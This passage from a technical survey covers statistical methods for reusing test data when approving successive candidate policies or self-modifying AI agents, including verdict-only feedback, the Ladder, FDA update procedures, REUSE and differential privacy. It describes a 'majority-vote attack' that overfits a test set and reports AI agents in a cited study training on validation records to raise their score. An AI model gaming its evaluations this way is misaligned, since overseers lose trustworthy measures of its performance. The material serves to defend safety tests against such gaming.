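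SPIN divides each new group of episodes between a training set and a test set, and keeps the old data in both. Chandak and colleagues write that each safety test should ideally use data that no earlier test has used. They reuse the test data anyway because a larger set gives tighter confidence intervals. They argue that the error from reuse can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming that conditions stay the same.

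Their results for a simulated recommendation system, in which users' interests change with the seasons, support that comparison. The table shows what percentage of the time each algorithm ran a policy worse than the safe one. The target was at most 5%.

| Safety test | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Test that ignores drift | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
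| No test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

Other versions of SPIN, with different splits of the data or a different search objective, had rates between 0.0% and 7.1%. Even if reuse caused all of the excess over 5%, it would add at most about two percentage points, while ignoring the drift added between 7 and 15.

The figures do not show how much of SPIN's excess comes from reuse. SPIN's confidence intervals are reliable only in the limit of many episodes, and its trend model may not fit the drift exactly. Either could push the rate above 5% even if every test used new data. But SPIN also requires one confidence bound to exceed another, which is stricter than testing the difference directly and could hide some of the increase caused by reuse. A version of SPIN with fresh test data would help separate these effects, but Chandak and colleagues do not report one.

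The 0.0% rate without drift is weak evidence that reuse is safe. Even with no safety test, the algorithm ran a worse policy only 9.4% of the time, so there were few unsafe candidates to catch. Drift makes unsafe candidates much more common, and SPIN's rate then exceeds its target.

Neither Daedalus2 nor SPIN has a proposer designed to exploit the test set. SPIN's search takes between 4 and 40 small optimisation steps per candidate, all on training data. In both algorithms, old test results influence the search mainly by affecting which policy runs next. Their error rates are therefore evidence about proposers that learn very little from each test. They are weak evidence about a proposer that receives every score, since the majority-vote attack needs only 99 scores to defeat a test corrected for 100 candidates.

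## Reporting only pass or fail and counting the possible histories

The majority-vote attack works because the proposer sees scores. Scores of 48% and 52% both mean that a candidate failed, but the proposer can use them to decide which way to flip it. Suppose the tester keeps the scores secret and reports only pass or fail. After 99 tests, the proposer has seen one of 2⁹⁹ possible histories. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of histories, so the tester can feasibly collect enough to cover every history at once.

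### The tree of verdicts

Once the proposer's training data, method and any random numbers it uses are fixed, its first candidate is fixed too. If it learns only the verdict from each test, there are two possible second candidates, one for each verdict, and four possible third candidates.

```
Test 1           Test 2                Test 3

                          ┌─ pass ──  candidate PP
         ┌─ pass ── candidate P
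         │                └─ fail ──  candidate PF
first candidate
         │                ┌─ pass ──  candidate FP
         └─ fail ── candidate F
                          └─ fail ──  candidate FF
```

A run of three tests uses only three of these seven candidates, but all seven are fixed before the tester looks at the test records. One could find candidate PF without looking at the records, by running the proposer and telling it "pass" and then "fail". The records determine which branch the run follows, but not which candidate is at each point of the tree. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each of the seven, and the union bound covers them all. Step 1 of the proof for a fixed list, which fails when the proposer sees scores, holds again here.

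The argument for Daedalus used an imaginary copy of the algorithm with only one history, in which every test failed. The tree extends this argument to every possible history. An approval may replace the current policy and so change what counts as a win. But the history determines which policy is current, so each point in the tree still represents one fixed comparison.

### The description-length theorem

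The same reasoning works for any limited form of feedback. Suppose the proposer always receives one of M possible messages about the test data, from a list fixed before anyone sees the data. Each message leads to one candidate, which the proposer works out without further access to the data. Then, for scores between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ: the sample averages of all M candidates are within

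√(ln(2M/δ)/(2n))

of their true averages. The proof has four steps.

1. Take one message. Its candidate does not depend on the test data, so by Hoeffding's inequality its sample average is off by more than ε, in either direction, with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²).
2. By the union bound, the probability that this happens to at least one of the M candidates is at most 2M exp(−2nε²).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.
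4. Whichever message the data produce, the proposer's actual candidate is one of the M, so the bound covers it.

If the proposer makes random choices, the proof holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and therefore overall.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* states the theorem in this form. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version: if something goes wrong with probability at most β for each fixed message, it goes wrong with probability at most Mβ when the data influence which of M possible messages is sent. This version holds for any kind of test and requires no assumption about how the data arise. The name comes from the log₂ M bits that are enough to describe any of the messages. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) relies on the same idea. It reconstructs a long series of queries from a short record of the mechanism's updates,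 then applies the union bound to every query that any such record could produce.

A safety test can use M instead of 2M because only scores that are too high matter. Each additional bit doubles M, which adds about 139 records in the running example, just as doubling a fixed list does.

### What 100 tests cost

With 100 tests, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 points, each a possible test. Limiting the whole-run error to 5% takes ln(2¹⁰⁰/0.05)/0.005 records, or 14,463 after rounding up. That is less than a tenth of the 152,100 records that 100 separate batches require.

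A limit on approvals reduces the number much further. Suppose the run ends at its third approval, so at most two approvals can come before any test. A test's position and the positions of the approvals before it identify the test. There are 100 possible tests with no earlier approval, 4,950 with one (the number of ways to choose two positions out of 100) and 161,700 with two. The total is 166,750, and ln(166,750/0.05)/0.005 gives 3,004 records.

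| When the run of at most 100 tests stops | Possible tests | Records for 5% whole-run error |
|---|---|---|
| At the first approval | 100 | 1,521 |
| At the second approval | 5,050 | 2,305 |
| At the third approval | 166,750 | 3,004 |
| At the fifth approval | 79,375,495 | 4,238 |
| Only after all 100 tests | 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 | 14,463 |

For a run that stops at its fifth approval, keeping one test set and covering all the possible histories takes 4,238 records, compared with up to 9,215 when the test set is emptied after each approval.

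When nearly every candidate fails, the verdicts reveal little because the proposer can predict most of them. A hundred unrestricted verdicts can carry almost 100 bits, whereas identifying one of 166,750 possible tests takes fewer than 18. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, an algorithm that answers yes-or-no questions about a holdout and stops after m questions or B "yes" answers, whichever comes first. They show that choosing questions adaptively then multiplies the error probability of each question by at most mᴮ. In their main use of the algorithm, "yes" means that a result failed validation, so the same method also suits a proposer whose candidates usually pass.

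All these figures allow for the worst possible proposer. The majority-vote attack does badly under verdict-only feedback even with 1,521 records. Each random candidate has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing, so the attacker almost always sees 99 failures and learns nothing about which candidates to flip. A proposer that already has a candidate close to the pass mark can learn more, because a small change may turn a fail into a pass. The larger totals allow for that proposer too.

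A tester who can't collect more records can raise the pass mark instead. With 1,521 records, the mark has to rise from 0.55 to about 0.57 if the run stops at the third approval, and to about 0.65 if approvals are unlimited. Raising the mark means that more safe candidates fail.

The small error allowed for each possible test also restricts the choice of confidence bound. This error is about 3 in 10 million when there are 166,750 possible tests, and about 4 × 10⁻³² for the full tree. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid at such levels, but Student's t-test and the bootstrap may be badly wrong, even where they work well at 5%. The calculation here divides the allowed error equally among the possible tests, although the union bound also permits unequal shares.

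### Verdict-only testing in software development

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) built this calculation into a tool for software teams, described in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*. In continuous integration, every change to a program triggers an automatic test. Their tool tests each new version of a machine-learning model and sends the developer a pass or a fail. For 32 tests with a margin of 0.05 and an error probability of 0.0001, it requires 6,279 labelled examples, which is the result of the running example's formula with a count of 2³² possible histories. Using a new test set for each model would require about 81,000 examples in total.

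The tool also has a mode that, like Daedalus, starts a new test set as soon as a model passes. Each set then needs only 2,536 examples, the same number needed to test 32 models fixed in advance. However, a set may last for only a few tests. Renggli and colleagues recommend this mode for conditions that models rarely meet, such as a gain of ten percentage points.

The margin affects the number of examples needed much more than the number of histories does. Reducing the margin from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the requirement from 6,279 examples to almost 157,000, which Renggli and colleagues consider impractical for a month of daily tests. Their method can use far fewer when a new model gives the same answers as the old one on most inputs, because the difference between the two then varies little. To test an improvement in accuracy to within one point, the general method needs about 642,000 examples,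 but about 67,000 are enough if the models disagree on at most 10% of inputs.

### What scores, margins and failure cases reveal

Developers usually want to know more than whether a candidate passed. The same calculation gives a price for each kind of detail.

An exact score on n records can take n + 1 values. Covering every history of 100 tests then takes about 246,000 records, which is more than using fresh data for each test would take. Rounding scores to whole percentage points leaves 101 values and reduces the total to about 92,000. The margin by which a candidate passed or failed is its score minus the pass mark, so reporting the margin reveals as much as reporting the score. The counting proof requires these totals, but a smaller sample might still be safe in practice.

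Releasing scores only for approved candidates requires far fewer records. An approved score rounded to a whole point has 46 possible values, from 55% to 100%. If the run ends at the third approval, at most two such scores can influence a later candidate, and 4,530 records are enough, compared with 3,004 for verdicts alone. Dwork and colleagues suggest that keeping a separate data set just for estimating such scores often uses data more efficiently.

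Reporting a list of the records on which a candidate lost is much worse than reporting only pass or fail. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, and 2ⁿ × exp(−0.005n) is greater than 1 for every n, so no number of records makes the bound useful. In the majority-vote attack, a proposer with this list can switch the action on exactly those records and win on all of them, while its true share stays at one half. The AI agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* did something similar, often by training on individual validation records, when they could read those records and were told to maximise the score.

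### The Ladder: scores only after a clear improvement

Blum and Hardt's Ladder shows that a public leaderboard can release some scores and still resist overfitting. It keeps track of the best score released so far and uses a fixed step size η. For each new submission, it does the following:

1. Compute the submission's score on the test data.
2. If this beats the best released score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and release it as the new best.
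3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

Scores run from 0 to 1 and each improvement is at least about η, so there can be only about 1/η improvements, however many submissions arrive. To describe a whole history, it is enough to list when the improvements came and which scores the Ladder released. This takes on the order of log(k/η)/η bits for k submissions. By the description-length theorem, the sampling error is then of order √(log(k/η)/(ηn)), and the step adds a further error of about η. A small step gives finer scores but allows more histories. Balancing the two errors gives a step, and a total error, of order

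(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The guarantee covers only the true score of the best submission so far. The Ladder gives no estimate for submissions that don't clearly improve on that score, so it doesn't have to answer every query accurately. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can have an error below order √(log(k)/n), even if entrants fix their submissions in advance.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* narrows this gap by adding random noise to the comparisons and the released scores, reducing the error to order n^(−2/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. It also proves that no leaderboard can do better than order n^(−1/3) if the scores it releases stay close to the scores on the test data. Halving the error therefore requires about eight times as many records with the Ladder, 5.7 times as many with the noisy version, and four times as many for a fixed list.

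A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step from the data, using the standard error of the difference between a new submission and the previous best. They give no proof for this version, but they tested it against a majority-vote attack adapted to it, in which the attacker kept every submission that raised the best score. The bias was no larger than the luckiest of k random submissions would produce. Each new best score is harder to beat, so k random submissions set only about log(k) records, and the attacker has few votes to combine. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder is usable but doesn't show whether it prevents overfitting.

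The step also made a large difference in more recent attacks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) generated 32,768 random rules for sending each question to one of two language models, then took a majority vote of the rules that set records. They tested this on HELM Capabilities, a benchmark with five groups of tasks. When the leaderboard released every new record, the vote came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 56.0% of trials. Requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point reduced this to 8.4%, but releasing scores for separate tasks under a similar rule raised it to 66.8%. They caution that larger steps can also hide real improvements.

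### A one-bit ladder

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* reduces the feedback to one bit per submission, which indicates whether a model beat the best so far on the validation data. The method stops the run after a set number of improvements, Kₘₐₓ, or queries, Tₘₐₓ, rather than requiring a minimum step.

The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. When the j-th improvement arrives, the other j − 1 improvements can be at any of the remaining Tₘₐₓ − 1 positions. The number of possible histories is therefore at most

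Nⱼ = C(Tₘₐₓ − 1, j − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b positions out of a. If the j-th improvement receives a share δⱼ of the allowed error, its score is within √(ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ)/(2n)) of the true value. The guarantee holds for all the improvements at once.

With 5,000 records, 50 queries, at most seven improvements and a total error of 5% divided equally, the first improvement has one possible history and a margin of 2.4 percentage points. The seventh has about 14 million possible histories, but its margin is only 4.7 points. Without the limit on improvements, there would be 2⁴⁹ histories, and the margin would be about 6.1 points.

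A sharper inequality than Hoeffding's narrows these margins when accuracy scores are far from 50%. At an accuracy of about 94%, the final interval shrinks from 4.7 points on each side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. This inequality would help little in the running example, where the shares that matter are close to 50%.

### When the calculation is valid

The test data must be independent of everything the proposer starts with. A proposer that has already seen the test records can build its first candidate around them, and limiting later feedback will not undo that. This can happen when a language model proposes the candidates, because its training data may include the test records. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* bars pretrained models from tasks where such overlap is likely, but acknowledges that the agents themselves may have memorised some of the data. Testing on records from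 after the model's training cutoff would address the problem more directly.

The proposer must also learn about the test records only from the verdicts. Blum and Hardt's simplest full leaderboard runs a separate Ladder for each team, which is safe only if nobody enters under several accounts. In the running example, if the tester covers every history, two teams that run 50 tests each and never communicate need 7,670 shared records. If they exchange verdicts, they count as a single proposer running 100 tests and need 14,463 records.

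Observing an approved policy's results in operation does not break this rule, because those results are new data and the old test records affect them only through the verdicts that led to the policy's deployment. Daedalus2 therefore comes close to satisfying the rule. The tree of verdicts would cover it if it predicted the best approved policy from training records alone and used a small enough error for each test.

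Finally, the tester must set the limits on tests and approvals before the run begins. A tester who plans for three approvals and then allows a fourth has gone beyond the 166,750 possible tests that the 3,004 records cover. Renggli and colleagues' tool enforces its limit with an alarm that signals the need for a new test set when the planned number of tests runs out. The developers can then use the old set to build their next models.

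## Approval procedures that divide one error budget over all histories

An equal split over all histories wastes most of the error budget, much of it on points in the tree of verdicts that a run could reach only through a very unlikely series of results. The tester can instead give larger shares to the tests that are more likely to happen, as long as the shares add up to at most δ and the tester fixes them without looking at the test data.

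*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents such procedures for updates to medical software. Four of the six authors worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which was interested in letting manufacturers update machine-learning software while keeping it safe and effective. Good medical test sets are hard to assemble, so a manufacturer may want to test many updates on the same set. Under these procedures, the manufacturer learns only whether each update passed.

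### Passing on the budget of an approved candidate

A tester who expects nearly every candidate to pass can give the whole 5% to the first test. If that candidate passes, the 5% moves to the second test, and so on until a candidate fails and testing ends. In the running example, 600 records are enough, however many candidates pass. The run follows a single branch of the tree, so the candidates on it form a fixed list. A mistake can happen only if the first unsafe candidate on that list passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

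Most testers want to continue after a failure. Feng and colleagues' general procedure allows this:

1. Before testing begins, give each point in the tree a share of the error budget, with the shares adding up to at most δ.
2. Test each candidate at the error level that its point currently holds.
3. If the candidate passes, divide its share among the tests that could follow, up to and including the next approval.
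4. If it fails, its share is spent.

In the simulations, when a candidate is approved, 80% of its share of the error budget goes to the next test, 80% of the remainder to the test after that, and so on. If a candidate tested at the 1% level passes, the level for the next test rises by 0.8 percentage points. If the next candidate fails, the level for the following test rises by 0.16 percentage points.

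The approved candidate's share of the error budget can be used again. If the candidate is safe, its test could not have led to a mistake, so its share was not needed. If it is unsafe, the run has already made a mistake, and further mistakes cannot raise the whole-run error.

The full proof uses a hypothetical case in which every safe candidate in the tree has passed and its share of the error budget has been handed on. Moving shares never increases their total, so the unsafe candidates' shares then add up to at most δ. Until an unsafe candidate passes, the real run has moved shares only from safe candidates, so no unsafe candidate has a larger share than in the hypothetical case. By the union bound, the probability that any unsafe candidate passes is at most δ.

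Statisticians developed this method for clinical trials that test several hypotheses. They draw the hypotheses as points and the transfers of budget as arrows. *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials* (2026) describes this approach as often easier to explain to clinical teams than more general methods. In a trial, every hypothesis is known from the start, but Feng and colleagues had to make the method work when most points in the tree never appear, so each error level depends only on the branch the run has followed.

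### Similar candidates and written update plans

Successive updates to a model often make similar predictions, so their scores on the test set tend to be too high or too low together. The union bound ignores this correlation. One of Feng and colleagues' extensions uses it within each series of failures that follows an approval. The tester chooses the current candidate's error level so that

P(the earlier candidates in the series fail and this one passes) ≤ this candidate's share,

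calculated on the assumption that all of them are unsafe.

Suppose two candidates each have a share of 2.5%. If their results are independent, the tester can test the second at about 2.56%. If the candidates are almost identical, they nearly always pass or fail together when tested at the same level, so the tester can test the second at almost 5%. The tester needs to compare only candidates that the proposer has submitted. Feng and colleagues calculate the probabilities with a normal approximation, so the error limit is approximate in small samples.

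In another extension, the developer writes an update plan before testing begins. The plan must give exact steps, including which data to use, how many observations to train on and how to choose the model's settings. The tester scores the planned models on the test data but never approves them or reveals their scores. The tester uses part of the error budget to bound how far each planned model's sample score can be from its true performance. A real candidate that closely resembles a planned model has almost the same sampling error, so this bound already covers much of its risk, and the tester can use a less strict threshold.

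If the developer follows the plan exactly, the correction needs to grow only with the number of tests, not the number of histories. For 100 tests in the running example, this would reduce the number of records required from 14,463 towards 1,521. A developer who departs from the plan loses some of this advantage, but the error limit still holds.

The FDA has since issued final guidance on written update plans for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Feng and colleagues' calculation requires a definite model at every step, so a plan that left room for the developer's judgement would not be enough.

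### Simulated updates and intensive-care data

To check error control, Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who tries to overfit. The developer tested 50 updates on 100 records, with an error limit of 10% for the whole run. The starting model was already the best possible, so every update was unacceptable. The developer changed the coefficients of irrelevant variables one at a time and kept going in the same direction after each approval.

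An uncorrected procedure, which tested each update at the 10% level, approved at least one bad update in 75% of runs. All the corrected procedures, including the equal split, kept this error rate within 10%. By the end, the uncorrected procedure's results implied that the AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

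We cannot tell from the 75% how much harm adaptive choice did, because repeated testing alone could explain the whole figure. Fifty independent tests at the 10% level can produce at least one mistake up to 99.5% of the time, even with fresh data for each. Running the same developer against fresh test data would help separate the two effects, but Feng and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

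Another simulation measured how many good updates each procedure approves. The developer refitted a model as new data arrived and could run up to 15 tests on a set of 800 records. To pass, an update had to beat the original model by a margin that rose by 0.01 after each approval.

| Procedure | Average number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Equal split over the tree | 2 |
| Passing on the budget | 4.5 |
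| Passing on the budget, with correlation between updates | 5 |
| Passing on the budget, with a written update plan | 5.5 |

The equal split allows each of the 32,767 possible tests an error of only about 3 in a million. The last approved model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with the equal split. Most of this improvement comes from passing on the budget. These results are for a developer whose updates are usually good, and a developer whose candidates nearly all fail has little budget to pass on.

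Feng and colleagues also used intensive-care records to predict, 30 minutes ahead, whether a patient's average blood pressure would fall below 65 mmHg for five minutes. They trained the first model on 40 admissions, refitted it as more admissions arrived, and tested 15 updates on the same 500 admissions. To be approved, an update had to raise the AUC and keep its average predicted risk within 0.05 of the actual rate. Over 40 repetitions, the procedures ranked in the same order as in the simulation, but the differences were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

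### REUSE: an error budget for runs of any length

Feng and colleagues set a maximum number of tests in advance, but an AI agent that keeps modifying itself may have no natural stopping point. Sun and colleagues propose a procedure for such agents, called REUSE, which sets an error budget for every round, however long the run lasts. In each round the proposer submits K candidates and learns only which one, if any, replaces the current system.

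On tasks that a system either passes or fails, REUSE compares each candidate with the current system using a paired sign test:

1. Run both systems on every test task, and set aside the tasks on which they get the same result.
2. Let M be the number of tasks that remain, and count how many of them the candidate wins.
3. Calculate the probability that M tosses of a fair coin would give at least that many heads.
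4. Approve the candidate only if this probability is no higher than the error level for its test. If several candidates qualify, choose the one with the largest gain.

A candidate that is no better than the current system wins each remaining task with probability at most one half. Step 3 therefore limits the chance of a mistake exactly, without a normal approximation.

The budget for each candidate depends on the round t and on the number p of earlier approvals. With a total allowed error of δ, it is

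b(t, p) = δ / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p of the t − 1 earlier rounds. To prove that the budgets add up to at most δ, Sun and colleagues count the candidates that could appear:

1. The p approvals could have come in any p of the earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. That gives C(t − 1, p) × K^p histories, each leading to K new candidates.
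2. Multiplying the number of these candidates by b(t, p) leaves δ / [t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2)].
3. The fraction 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] equals 1/(p + 1) − 1/(p + 2), so its sum over all values of p is 1. Round t therefore uses at most δ/[t(t + 1)].
4. By the same calculation, the sum of 1/[t(t + 1)] over all rounds is 1, so the whole run uses at most δ.

With δ = 0.05 and K = 8, each candidate in round 1 has an error budget of 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. In round 200, after three approvals, the budget is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷. An equal split over every history of 200 rounds would give each candidate far less, about 10⁻¹⁹².

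By default, half of each budget goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. Suppose there are 2,000 test tasks and the two systems get different results on 200 of them. In round 1, the candidate must win 123 of the 200, an observed gain of 2.3 percentage points. In round 200, after three approvals, it must win 160, an observed gain of 6 points.

### The Covertype experiment

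Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a data set for predicting the type of forest at a location. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. Each procedure ran 30 times with 2,000 test records and 30 times with 10,000. The researchers counted an approval as false if the change did not improve accuracy on 50,000 separate records hidden from every procedure. They used the same records to estimate the true gain from the start of the run to the end, shown here in percentage points.

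| Procedure | False approvals, 2,000 records | True gain, 2,000 records | False approvals, 10,000 records | True gain, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the highest score if it improves | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Equal split over 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

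The equal split in this experiment divides 5% by the 1,600 comparisons a run can make, not by the number of possible histories. Its proposer also saw the test-set scores, so the union bound does not protect it against adaptive choice. The equal split still made no false approvals, so the experiment does not isolate the harm from adaptive choice. Many of the 75 false approvals in the top row could have come from choosing the luckiest of eight scores and requiring no margin.

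The experiment does show a gain in power. With 2,000 records, REUSE improved the classifier three times as much as the equal split did. This advantage probably came mainly from submitting larger improvements rather than from the budget formula, because REUSE also screened its candidates on 20,000 development records before using the test set. In ten further runs with the same settings, it used the test set only about four times per run, and t counts only those uses. If each use tested one candidate, a fourth test after two approvals would have a sign-test level of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as the equal split's 3.1 × 10⁻⁵.

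Another variant, which sent one candidate to the test set in every round, supports this explanation. It averaged 1.0 approvals per run with 2,000 records, against 1.3 for the equal split, and 3.3 against 6.5 with 10,000 records. Covering all the histories therefore reduced the number of approvals, but screening on separate data more than made up for this when the test set was small.

The final test still matters when screening is weak. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 records and lowered the standard for submission. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that were no better than the current system and approved 47 that were better. A version that skipped the test approved six changes that did not improve the system.

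Adding the lower bounds on individual improvements gives a guaranteed minimum total gain. With 2,000 records, this minimum averaged 0.92 points, although the true gain was about 7. Comparing the final system directly with the original, using a separate 5% error allowance, gave a higher minimum of 3.10 points because it subtracts one margin for error instead of one per approval. The proposer should not see either figure during the run, since both reveal more about the test data than the verdicts do.

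### What stops a long run of policy tests

The same procedures can apply to safety tests of policies. The tester compares each candidate with the current policy and reveals only whether the candidate replaces it. If the tester compares average performance, then with probability at least 95% every approved policy is better than the one before it, and therefore better than the original. With logged data, the tester has to compare importance-weighted returns instead of counting wins. For scores within known limits, Sun and colleagues provide a version of REUSE that replaces the sign test with a lower confidence bound on the average difference.

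The table applies the REUSE formula to the running example, using Hoeffding's inequality, 3,004 records and one candidate per round. The whole error budget goes to the approval test.

| Test number | Earlier approvals | Share of wins needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52.7% |
| 100 | 0 | 54.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 56.2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 55.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 61.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 74.1% |

With the same number of records, a tester who plans for at most 100 tests and stops at the third approval can keep the pass mark at 55% throughout. REUSE starts with a lower mark and doesn't limit the number of tests or approvals, but its mark eventually rises above 55%. Failures raise the mark slowly, while approvals raise it much faster because they greatly increase the number of possible histories. As the current policy improves, large improvements also become harder to find. A long run therefore tends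 to stall when the proposer can no longer produce improvements large enough to pass.

Some of this tightening would happen even with fresh data. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) describes the same problem in clinical trials that keep adding hypotheses, where dividing a fixed error budget over an open-ended series leaves later tests with little power. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, developed more powerful methods for such a series, but these require test results that are independent or depend only on results close in time. Reusing one test set can violate this requirement by making every result depend on all the earlier ones.

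Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a class of threshold tests on bounded scores, thresholds must rise with the number of approvals. Their proof uses a version of the majority-vote attack that needs only verdicts. In each candidate, the proposer combines a small real improvement with a random change that has no true effect. It sizes the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the random change happens to score well on the test records. After many approvals, it combines the random changes that passed into one last candidate with no real improvement. If the thresholds stay a fixed factor below roughly the rate in REUSE's formula, the probability of a false approval approaches 1 as the test set and the number of approvals grow.

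A tester who finds these thresholds too strict could accept a weaker guarantee. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes TRUST, a method that limits the expected proportion of approved updates that are unacceptable, instead of the chance of approving any. The paper compares TRUST with two methods that limit the whole-run error, using 200 validation examples and 30 rounds. One of those methods approved nothing, and the other approved three updates across all 30 runs. TRUST raised performance in every setting, and on average 2.78% of the updates it approved did not improve performance. Its formal limit was much looser, at 30%, and only updates that lowered performance by at least ten percentage points counted as unacceptable.

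TRUST's guarantee also depends on an assumption about how much reuse can inflate scores. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues allowed for an increase of 0.01 on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss counts 0. The majority-vote attack on the running example produced an increase of 0.08. The paper gives no way to work out the right allowance from the data, so the guarantee is hard to rely on when the proposer might be exploiting the test set.

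A tester who collects a new test set can keep the stricter guarantee and restart the REUSE formula at t = 1 and p = 0, as long as the error budgets for all the sets add up to at most δ. Reserving half of the 5% budget for a second set raises the first set's pass mark for test 100 after two approvals only from 56.2% to 56.3%. If the second set also has 3,004 records, its first pass mark is 52.9%.

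## Adding noise to test results: differential privacy

A tester can report scores as well as verdicts, and still limit the whole-run error, by adding random noise to each candidate's score. The noise hides how a candidate did on any particular record, so a proposer gets almost no information about individual records and can't fit a candidate to them.

### What noise does to the majority vote

If the tester adds noise to the scores, the proposer in the majority-vote attack flips some candidates wrongly. Let s = 1/(2√n) be the standard deviation of the sampling error in one score, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The noise multiplies the average advantage of a flipped candidate by s/√(s² + σ²), so the vote's expected share on the test records becomes

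Φ(√(2k/(πn)) × s/√(s² + σ²)).

With 1,521 records, s is about 0.013. Noise with σ = 0.05 then lowers the vote's expected share from 0.58 to 0.52, which is below the pass mark of 0.55.

Noise of that size also causes errors. A candidate with a true share of 0.50 would get a reported score of 0.55 or more about 17% of the time. More records shrink the sampling error, so less noise is needed to hide it. A proposer could try a different attack, so the tester needs a rule for choosing the noise that works against all attacks, which differential privacy provides.

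### Differential privacy in two data sets

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. Researchers developed it so that organisations could publish statistics without exposing anyone's data. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) points out that the same property is useful even when the records are not about people.

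A randomised procedure M is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for every two data sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and for every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(S′) ∈ E) + γ.

When ε is small, the two data sets produce almost the same distribution of outputs. The second parameter, γ (δ in most papers), allows for rare outputs whose probability ratio exceeds the bound.

Suppose a candidate wins on 330 of 600 records. A second data set is identical except that one of those wins is a loss, so the candidate wins on 329. An exact score distinguishes the two with certainty, because only the first gives 0.55. Suppose the tester instead adds Laplace noise to the score, with a scale of 1/60. The density of this noise falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The probability of a reported score of 0.55 or more is then 0.500 with the first data set and 0.452 with the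 second. The ratio is e^0.1, or about 1.105, and no other outcome has a larger ratio. Changing any one record moves the average of 600 scores by at most 1/600, so the reported score is (0.1, 0)-differentially private.

In general, adding Laplace noise with scale 1/(εn) to the average of n scores between 0 and 1 makes the result (ε, 0)-differentially private. Gaussian noise is the usual choice for a long series of answers, but it requires a γ above zero because its probability ratio has no upper limit in the far tails.

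Anything the proposer works out from the reported scores without looking at the records again, including its next candidate, is at least as private as the scores. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how the proposer chooses candidates.

### How the protection weakens over many answers

A proposer could submit the same candidate k times and average the reported scores, which would reduce the noise by a factor of √k. The protection must therefore weaken by at least a factor of √k over k queries. Composition theorems show that it does not have to weaken much faster than this, even when each query depends on earlier answers.

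To see why, take two data sets that differ in one record. An answer's privacy loss is the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer is with the first data set than with the second. With Gaussian noise, the loss has a mean of at most ρ = 1/(2n²σ²) and a standard deviation of at most √(2ρ). Losses can be positive or negative, so over k answers they partly cancel. Their total has a mean of at most kρ and a standard deviation of at most √(2kρ). When kρ is small, the standard deviation, which grows like √k, is much larger than the mean. These bounds also hold when the proposer chooses queries adaptively, because once the earlier answers are fixed, the next query is the same for both data sets.

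Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, collect the exact formulas. For any γ, k answers with Gaussian noise are together (ε, γ)-differentially private with

ε = kρ + 2√(kρ × ln(√(πkρ)/γ)).

A similar theorem covers Laplace noise. Suppose a tester gives 10,000 answers, each with ε = 0.001. Adding the ε values gives 10, which would allow one record to make some outcome 22,000 times as likely. The composition theorem reduces the total to 0.53, with γ set at one in a million.

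### The transfer theorem

Differential privacy limits what the answers reveal about the test records, but a safety test needs answers that are close to the truth. By the transfer theorem, if a mechanism's answers are differentially private and close to the sample averages, they are also close to the population averages.

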